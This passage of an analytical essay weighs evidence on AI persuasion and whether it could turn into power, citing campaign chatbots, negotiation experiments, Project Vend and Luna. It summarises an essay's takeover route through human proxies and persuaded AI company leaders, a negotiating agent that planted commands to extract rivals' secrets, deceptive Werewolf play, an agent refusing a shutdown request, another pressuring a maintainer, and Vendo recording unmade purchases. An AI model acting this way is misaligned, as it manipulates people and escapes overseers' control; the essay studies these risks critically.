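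Because the factors multiply, doubling any of them doubles the result, but some have much more room to rise than others. A chatbot twice as persuasive would leave 680 supporters instead of 340. If the effect didn't fade, perhaps because the campaign texted people the day before the vote, 884 would remain. With no rivals, 850 would. Engagement could in principle rise nearly sixtyfold from 1.7%, and it varies most between settings, so it matters more than further gains in persuasive skill.

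The result could easily be smaller. If the effect faded to 14% of its original size, as it did after ten months in the expert comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 120 supporters would remain. Presidential preferences also moved much less than views on college fees. People who answer a political text are unlikely to be average voters, and many may already support the candidate. With those supporters, the chatbot would gain little by arguing and more by asking them to act, as the petition experiments suggest.

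### The case that mass persuasion mostly fails

Sceptics of AI persuasion point to decades of disappointing results from campaigns run by people. Simon and Altay (2025) collect much of this evidence in *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments on contact with voters, such as canvassing and mail, and estimated an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections. Their own nine experiments also averaged zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found that political adverts had small effects across 59 randomised experiments, regardless of context, message, sender or receiver.

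More exposure doesn't seem to help much. Simon and Altay describe an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 American election cycle, so a lack of material probably wasn't holding them back.

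Simon and Altay attribute these results to voters' existing loyalties and habits. Party loyalty often forms early in life and filters what people hear later. People tend to trust their own experience over what others tell them, and to seek out sources they already agree with. Their attention is also limited, and during an election they already receive more messages than they can take in. On this view, AI makes political content cheaper to produce, but a lack of content wasn't what limited persuasion.

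These findings can be reconciled with the chatbot experiments, because a chatbot could be very persuasive in conversation while a campaign that used it had too small an effect to detect. At Parsi's rate of engagement, the calculation gives an effect of 0.03 points among everyone the campaign texted. A field experiment with 850,000 people in each group would have a standard error of about 0.08 points on a yes-or-no outcome, so it would almost certainly not detect an effect that small.

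The argument about attention also applies to influence operations, organised and usually covert attempts to sway a public, often by a foreign government. Flooding social media with machine-written posts achieves little if hardly anyone reads them. Simon and Altay add that crude fakes already satisfy people who want to believe a story, so better ones make little difference. The argument about attention applies less to fake accounts that reply to people who are already arguing. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a benign version of this technique. Researchers had models answer hostile users in political forums on Reddit, and raters judged the replies more likely to bring those users back to civil discussion when the model had seen their earlier posts. An operation that used the technique for a worse purpose wouldn't need to draw anyone into a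 conversation. It would still need accounts that people trusted, and the platform could close them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the claims about skill as well as reach. In *AI as Normal Technology* they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform people working with AI tools at persuasion. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, lists their predictions about persuasion and forecasting among those that events have disproved or soon will. The expert comparison of 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because its software stopped the human persuaders from pasting in AI-written replies. If a team's best tactic turned out to be sending whatever the model wrote, the prediction would be true but no longer reassuring, because the people would add nothing to the model's persuasiveness.

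### When people start the conversation

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that chatbots already have an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT and its main competitors had 121 million daily users in March 2025, all of whom chose to open a conversation. If 1% of them asked about politics each day, a figure invented for illustration, there would be about 1.2 million such conversations daily. One day's total would be slightly more than the researchers expected from advertising to half the adults in the United States.

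The actual share of people who get political information from chatbots is uncertain. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, writes that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections, and Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, see chatbots increasingly replacing search engines. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey that found only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information, and 27% trusted it for that purpose. Chatbot use has grown a lot since that survey.

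Nobody has told the chatbot in these conversations to win a vote, as a campaign would, but opinions may shift anyway. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), researchers asked Americans why they leaned towards Joe Biden or Trump, then had them exchange five rounds of messages about the two candidates with a model that had no instruction to favour either. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that nearly 20% of the Trump supporters reduced their support. Some of them would have given a lower rating the second time anyway, and a slightly less enthusiastic supporter usually still votes for the same candidate. The direction of the shift matters because if a popular model consistently leans one way, its small effects on millions of users add up instead of cancelling out.

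But a politician who dislikes what a chatbot tells voters can weaken its influence by calling it partisan, even if the accusation is unfair. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Users can also ask another company's model the same question, if they think of it.

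### Who holds the influence

Vargiu and Nai ask in their commentary who controls this capacity. It could be the model, the person or organisation that uses it, or the company that supplies it.

Parsi's campaign receives every conversation, a summary and a score for how far the voter agrees with the candidate. Convos scores voters from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign, so that its clients know whom to contact again. These records give the campaign power as well as influence, because they last even if the persuasion wears off. The conversations can also reveal things voters wouldn't tell a canvasser. Santalucia described a woman who wrote to Vector's agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone about before.

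The model has the weakest claim to lasting influence, because it doesn't decide which voters to text or which candidate to support, and the campaign gets the list of promising contacts. The model would gain such influence only if someone gave it access to that list and let it decide what to do next.

The argument that AI persuasion concentrates influence is stronger for model suppliers, and it depends mostly on them. A change in post-training like the one that seems to have made GPT-4o more persuasive can reach every user of a model at once. A supplier also determines whose arguments a model makes well. Vargiu and Nai report that in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model. Campaigns using such chatbots would not necessarily know about this difference.

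Firms that run many conversations also collect evidence about what works. Vector claims 35,000 conversations, more than half the 56,283 that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. Vector's data would be less useful for training, because the researchers asked people's opinions before and after each conversation, while a vendor mostly has the voters' replies. A vendor could remove much of that difference by adding two survey questions.

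The argument for wider access is that persuasive models are cheap. The small Llama model in the levers study, with a reward model choosing its replies, was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicts that AI will make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats, who can't afford staff to personalise emails and text donors. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, claims that AI cut its drafting time for fundraising appeals by a third in the 2024 cycle. Santalucia, who sells the technology, calls it "democratizing".

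Some outsider candidates who used AI have had some success. Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat, beat Biden in the 2024 primary in American Samoa after campaigning with AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) also describes Takahiro Anno, an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo, whose AI avatar answered 8,600 questions from voters. Anno came fifth of 56 candidates. Neither case shows how much of the result came from AI. The American Prospect notes that some of these uses were publicity stunts, which drew attention because they were new.

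If engagement is the scarce factor, influence is more likely to be concentrated. A challenger can rent the same model as an incumbent, but not the incumbent's list of phone numbers, and neither has an audience close to that of the company that runs a popular chatbot. Cheap models would spread influence more evenly among campaigns that already reach similar numbers of voters, and their efforts would partly cancel out.

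Few rules govern political persuasion by AI. Most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI, according to CBS News. Vargiu and Nai expect regulation to include disclosure, limits on political outreach and transparency about developers' post-training goals. Disclosure would probably do little to protect people who are already in a conversation, because Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. It might deter some people from starting one. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, and reports penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade. Labels on campaign texts would not affect chatbots that people choose to consult themselves. Rules on post-training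 could apply to the suppliers of those chatbots, which may be influencing voters unintentionally.

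## Do the findings carry over to other routes to power?

A campaign that wins supporters with a chatbot still needs money, allies and somebody who can do the job after the election. Premise 5 is that an AI could gain such things as well. This could be true by analogy, if a model learned to bargain, organise and govern from text as it learned to persuade. It could also be true by conversion, if a model could talk people into paying it, joining it or acting for it, and so needed none of those skills. Tests of those skills are evidence about the analogy, while conversion depends on how much persuasion can get from people who have something to lose and time to reconsider.

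### What makes persuasion an easy case

Persuading a stranger online suits a language model for several reasons. The whole exchange is text, so even the octopus on the telegraph line could manage some of it. It is also short, so the model has little to remember. People have recorded an enormous number of examples of persuasion. The target cooperates, at least by reading and answering the messages. A rating or donation shows at once whether the attempt succeeded, so developers can find out what works and train on it.

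The table shows scores for other routes to power on the same features. The scores are rough judgements, and every route has easier and harder versions. A fundraiser who asks strangers for £20 has a much simpler job than one who spends three years on a single wealthy donor.

| Route | Runs through text | Many recorded examples | Short contact | Cooperative target | Success shows at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
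| Persuasion, as in the experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fundraising (small gifts) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Negotiation (a single deal) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Fraud | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Coalition building | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Running an organisation | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Political strategy | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |

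Fundraising is the route most like the persuasion experiments, and there too Claude beat the professional canvassers. Fraud also seems to suit a model, because a payment clearly shows success and a fraudster doesn't need the victim's trust afterwards. Researchers can't defraud people, so there is little experimental evidence of how often a model would succeed. The closest test is the bookshop experiment, in which few shoppers noticed any bias in the chatbot that hid its intent.

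Building coalitions, running organisations and planning political strategy all involve long contact with people and slow feedback. A coalition may take years to build, and its leaders may never know which decision saved it. Minutes and memoirs record a great deal of what leaders did, but they can't show what would have happened otherwise. They also cover far fewer cases than sales letters do.

### Bargaining

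A negotiator has to persuade somebody who wants the opposite. Each side usually has a private limit, such as the lowest price a seller will take, and gains by learning the other's limit without revealing its own. Negotiation resembles the hidden form of the MindGames experiment, where o3 did badly against a bot that offered no information unprompted.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several small OpenAI models bargained over a price that could fall between about $225,000 and $235,000. Human negotiators opened near the middle of the range and settled there. The models all opened at $225,000 when buying, and two of them tended to end up there whichever side they played. That is the best possible price for a buyer and the worst for a seller, so the models failed mostly as sellers. Several revealed their lowest price early when selling, although their instructions forbade it.

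Overall results can hide this kind of weakness. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, programs that use probabilities to calculate the most profitable move. The Bayesian agents pressed for the largest gain and often rejected offers, while people made concessions out of a sense of fairness. The language models made cautious proposals and accepted most offers. Even so, the players' total gain could look much the same. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), which proposes a new way to study negotiation, cites the experiment as a warning that very different behaviour can produce similar outcomes. For power, the division of the gains matters more than their total, and an agent that accepts most offers will do well only while the offers are fair.

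Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a much larger test. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other. There were about 120,000 negotiations, including ones over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

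Agents instructed to be warm earned less per deal than colder agents, but they reached deals more often, and so earned more overall when there were several issues to trade against one another. Agents instructed to be dominant earned more per deal, but the two sides together gained less.

The agent that claimed the most value used a technique that would not work on a person. Its messages contained commands that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, and it then resisted any offer worse than the one it knew it could get. Its counterparts' ratings of how the negotiation had felt put it in the bottom 4% of the competition. The best all-round agent had instructions to work out its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted before it spoke. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top both for the value it claimed and for its counterparts' satisfaction.

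Negotiation textbooks have recommended this kind of preparation for decades, so GPT-4o-mini had probably seen the advice in pretraining. It still needed a person to tell it to use the advice, much as the models in the levers study needed an instruction to use facts. The tournament also consisted of single encounters, so the agent that extracted secrets never faced anyone who remembered it.

By March 2024, 259 people had also completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and their ratings of the experience correlated moderately (0.54) with the ratings that agents gave. An AI counterpart's ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to how an agent comes across to people, but the correlation doesn't show how much money the agent would win from a person.

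### Trading real possessions

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had models bargain over things people owned. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. One bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

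Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from one run. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, which was then the company's strongest. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth roughly an eighth of that. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

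The participants hardly noticed, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance would often produce.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to what it sold or at what price. Instructions mattered a great deal in the tournament, but entrants there had days to test and rewrite a complete strategy, while Anthropic's staff mentioned a preferred style in an interview of less than ten minutes.

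Opus's advantage fits the analogy, because the generally better model was also the better bargainer. Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from text rather than post-training. None of these experiments tested a model against professional negotiators with a lot at stake, and for persuasion, the comparison with experts changed the conclusions.

### Lying to survive a vote

Strategy games test something closer to politics, since players have to form and break alliances. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, describes how models playing Werewolf claimed false identities, made up stories and turned the group against rivals. More advanced models were more persuasive and therefore better players.

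The game shares most of the features that make persuasion easy. It runs through text, it ends quickly, and each vote shows who succeeded. People also play it on internet forums, so pretraining text probably includes complete games. The survey reports that some agents negotiated or coordinated in sophisticated ways, while others behaved inconsistently, made poor use of memory or failed to update their beliefs. These faults matter more for a party leader, who has to remember for years who promised what to whom, than for a player in a game that lasts one evening.

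### Running a shop

A shopkeeper makes many small sales and bargains, and must also keep track of stock, cash and promises. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Claude ran in the company's San Francisco lunchroom, in a project with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. In the second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, loss-making weeks became rare and the business expanded to New York and London.

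The newer models probably account for some of the improvement, but Anthropic also made other changes. It gave the agent a customer database, better web access and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Claude could presumably have recited that rule in the first phase, since any handbook for shopkeepers contains it. The new procedure helped by making the agent apply the rule every time, and Anthropic compares it to an organisation's memory.

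Supervision by another AI helped much less. Anthropic installed a second agent, running on the same model, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made both agents behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

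Andon Labs later gave a bigger job to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also mixed up employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

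They were right. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who visited after five months. The $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, sales were far below the cost of running the model, and there were no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written the relevant policy but lost track of it, and acted only after a reminder.

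A person with no experience might also have lost $40,000 on a gift shop in five months, and nobody opened a second shop with a human manager for comparison. The kinds of mistakes Luna made are more informative than the loss. It could handle tasks that take one conversation, such as interviewing an applicant, but had trouble sticking to its own decisions over several months.

Vendo, another Andon agent, had the same difficulty within a much shorter time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked it to buy supplies for a conference. Under dozens of simultaneous requests, Vendo recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, said it is very good at a single task and gets overwhelmed by a hundred. He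 also doubted that people could do much better than AI at running a vending machine, the simplest of his company's businesses.

These results fit the table better than they fit the idea that models learn a general social skill from text. Models do well in short exchanges where the outcome is obvious, but have difficulty when the work goes on for weeks. Memory and follow-through may improve quickly, as the second phase of Project Vend suggests, but most of that improvement would come from better software and training rather than reading more text.

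### Finding someone to do it for you

An AI that can't manage a shop might still recruit a person who can. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could choose a human proxy, or more realistically several, and help them take over a country.

The essay starts from historical precedent. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. Such open ambition for power is rare but common among dictators, which suggests that they didn't succeed by luck alone. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. An AI could also wait for a chance, or help to destabilise a society. Because most ambitious people fail, the AI would support many proxies and concentrate on the ones who made progress. A successful proxy would have enough power for the AI's purposes, since twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build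 whatever the state needed.

The essay's evidence that an AI could find human proxies comes partly from religion and partly from chatbots. Some people have become so attached to a chatbot's persona that they have acted in its interest and wrecked their own lives. The essay concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that better models will affect others too. It also suggests that an AI could take a shorter route by persuading the leaders of AI companies, who tend to be optimistic about AI and biased towards what they helped build. A company under an AI's influence would have access to almost a billion users and to software that runs nearly everywhere. The essay predicts that a real takeover would use faster methods, and describes this route to show that persuasion slightly better than a person's would be enough.

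The argument about ambition is weaker than it looks. Suppose that one person in 100 million becomes a dictator, and that extreme ambition is 1,000 times as common among dictators as in the whole population. By Bayes' rule, an extremely ambitious person then has 1,000 times the average chance of becoming a dictator, which is still only one in 100,000. If an AI backed 1,000 such people as proxies, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 1%. The AI's help might raise that probability a great deal, but anyone making the argument would have to show how much. The proxies' chances would also not be independent, because they would compete for the same office and exposing one could expose the rest.

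The chatbot cases show that some people will act for a machine. However, these people kept the conversations going themselves, and there is no sign that anyone was steering them towards a particular goal. A power-seeking AI would need people who were competent and devoted to it over a long period.

A reader of the essay asked what an AI would do with its new power if it couldn't run a civilisation without people, and how the result would differ from a company boss imposing a set of values on everyone. Another reader replied that the AI would convince people it was safe, speed up the production of robots that could replace them, and only then take over. In this scenario, persuasion gives other abilities time to develop.

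### Power without a plotting machine

Conversion doesn't require an AI with aims of its own. Political movements, companies and governments could use persuasive AI to keep their members loyal and win new ones. Influence over the future might then pass gradually to the few groups that held the most conversations and learned the most from them, without anyone seizing it. People could also become worse at noticing other dangers, because more of what they heard would come from AI used to persuade them.

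A small advantage can matter a good deal in this version. Suppose taking control of a charity requires five people to agree in turn, and each normally agrees one time in five. All five would agree about once in 3,100 attempts (0.2⁵). If an AI coach made each agreement 30% more likely, raising the chance from 20% to 26%, all five would agree about once in 840 attempts (0.26⁵). That is 3.7 times as likely but still very unlikely, so the tool would help most where a group can easily make hundreds of attempts and survive the failures.

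### Why influence may not turn into power

The essay grew out of a debate with a friend, who held that the market for power is mostly efficient, meaning that people have already found the easy ways to gain power and rivals have learned to counter them. People also adapt to new tricks, whereas a computer with a security flaw stays exposed until somebody repairs it. Most people who try to take over a country fail, which gives the friend's view some support, but successful revolutions show that the market sometimes breaks down, usually in a crisis.

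Trust is a more common obstacle. Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on, and its success with the Save the Children donors did not carry over to their second bonus, so an AI that asked Anna for money every week would need a better reason each time.

The strongest reply is that an AI can also earn trust in the ordinary way. Someone who has received a thousand good answers from a chatbot about recipes, tax and a sick parent has good reason to trust it, and might follow the one answer that serves somebody else's interest. Reputation would not necessarily protect this person, because victims must first notice that something has gone wrong, and in Project Deal they mostly didn't.

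Verification works better where the stakes are high, because institutions expect people to be persuasive and don't rely on their honesty. A large payment may need two signatures, and a board may ask its own lawyers about a contract. In such cases the persuader has to convince several people in a row, so the arithmetic of the five agreements applies again. Some checks need only one careful person. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had pressured a real software maintainer, who refused.

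The proxy plan also depends on the proxy staying loyal. Once he holds office, he has an army, a budget and his own interests, and the AI can influence him only through advice. According to the essay, AI surveillance will make it easier for future dictators to control their subordinates. But the AI would need to control the dictator, who could order somebody to switch off the surveillance. It would have to keep persuading him for as long as it wanted to use him, because the effects of a single conversation mostly disappear within months.

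### Is human persuasion already near its limit?

One reader of the essay offered a more basic reason for doubt. Persuasion has affected who survived and had children for a very long time, so evolution may already have optimised the human mind for it. The same isn't true of mathematics, so machines should surpass people at mathematics long before they surpass them at persuasion.

The 2026 expert comparison has made this prediction outdated for written persuasion. But the AI won mainly by writing more, so the kind of limit the reader had in mind could still apply to how much a person can achieve with a few well-chosen words. That limit doesn't restrict a system that can write hundreds of words a second.

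Evolution also acted on speech between people who knew one another, so there was little selection pressure to perfect written arguments about public policy between strangers. It shaped listeners as well as speakers, and if people became harder to persuade as others became better at persuading, the balance between them is little evidence of how good a persuader could become.

Another reply is that most people may be open to some persuader, such as a particular preacher, salesman or cult leader, even though nobody persuades everyone. A system that could imitate whichever persuader suited each listener would outperform any one of them if they appealed to different people. Suppose ten persuaders each win over 20% of the public. If they all appeal to the same people, a system that combined them would still win over only 20%. If their appeal is independent, so that being persuaded by one doesn't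 change the chance of being persuaded by another, the system would win over 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The true figure presumably lies between these two and depends on the subject. On political issues the overlap is probably large, since personalisation added so little in the levers study. For religion, romance or loyalty to a movement, what attracts one person may repel another, so the combination could gain much more. It would still have to work out which approach suits whom, and a bad first attempt makes the listener wary.

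Some of what makes people persuasive also can't be written down. Another reader observed that the same words have different effects coming from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI, and that the cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games. A text model can't copy any of this, although it could try to persuade a charismatic person to help.

### Asking for £20 and holding an office for a year

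A single request for money is the most favourable case for both forms of premise 5. Suppose a chatbot asks Anna for £20 for the night shelter. Persuasive skill has already carried over from changing opinions to raising small donations. Conversion is immediate too, since the money can pay for something else. The chatbot can fail with four people out of five and still raise a useful sum, and a clumsy message loses it one donor. Its main limitation is finding enough people who will read the request.

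Suppose an AI has to remain chair of the council's housing committee for a year, and the other members can replace the chair at any meeting. The chair makes perhaps ten promises a week, or 520 a year, to people who talk to one another. Even if the AI kept each promise with a probability of 99.9%, it would have only a 59% chance of keeping them all (0.999⁵²⁰). Committees forgive mistakes, and they forgive a persuasive chair more often. But each excuse makes people less willing to accept the next, and a rival on the committee has good reason to keep a list of broken promises. Luna's record is the closest evidence on the analogy, and Luna had trouble keeping to a lateness policy for a shop with a handful of staff.

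Knowledge learned from text seems more likely to become influence if Anna holds the office and the AI advises her. She has the memory, the legal standing and the friendships, and the AI supplies figures, speeches and answers to objections. A better adviser could well help her keep the post. Whether the AI would then have power depends on whether she could do without it and whether she would follow its advice against her own judgement. Experiments built around one conversation can't test either condition, and both might change after a year of good advice.

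The founders of Andon Labs put Luna in charge of the shop because they wanted to see what would happen. Luna didn't win the post with its management skills or talk anyone into handing over a lease. The founders now offer software that lets other people hand over a business in the same way. Delegation of this kind may put AI agents in positions of authority sooner than persuasion does.

A position is still not the same as power. According to Lichtenberg, Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff and guarantees their pay. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to look for something in the back because he doesn't want to leave customers unattended. The staff follow Luna's other instructions in return for wages, which is trade rather than persuasion, and Andon pays the wages.

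### When the AI is the one being persuaded

Anyone who holds an office also has to resist persuasion, and models have often done this badly. During Project Vend, staff held a vote to name the new chief executive agent. An employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for one name, and the shopkeeping agent believed it without evidence. It then confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and announced that a staff member, Mihir, had won the job. Another time, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later talked a vending machine agent into giving away its entire stock.

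Vendo was harder to fool. One *Fortune* editor forged a letter on hotel notepaper that mentioned senior colleagues by name, and Vendo still rejected the request. It also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a person. That refusal is hard to interpret because the test involved neither Vendo's owner nor any real need to stop it. An agent that refused its owner would be the system Hinton warned about, but one that obeyed anyone who told it to stop would be useless to its owner.

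Models can also persuade one another. Maritaca AI's *Persuasion by artificial intelligence* studied 540 five-turn conversations and found that assistants often wrote misleading essays they would have refused to write if asked only once. More capable persuaders succeeded more often, and continuing past the third or fourth turn added little.

This matters for premise 5 because agents increasingly handle purchases, contracts and correspondence. Persuading an agent with a budget is a form of conversion that requires no knowledge of people. Such an agent also has the features that make persuasion easy, since it reads text, answers at once, tries to be helpful and shows immediately whether it has agreed. Because copies of a model behave alike, an approach that works on one will probably work on the others until the supplier corrects the fault. A fraudster, by contrast, has to start again with each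 human victim. As a safeguard throughout the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay for anything itself and required a person to approve each purchase.
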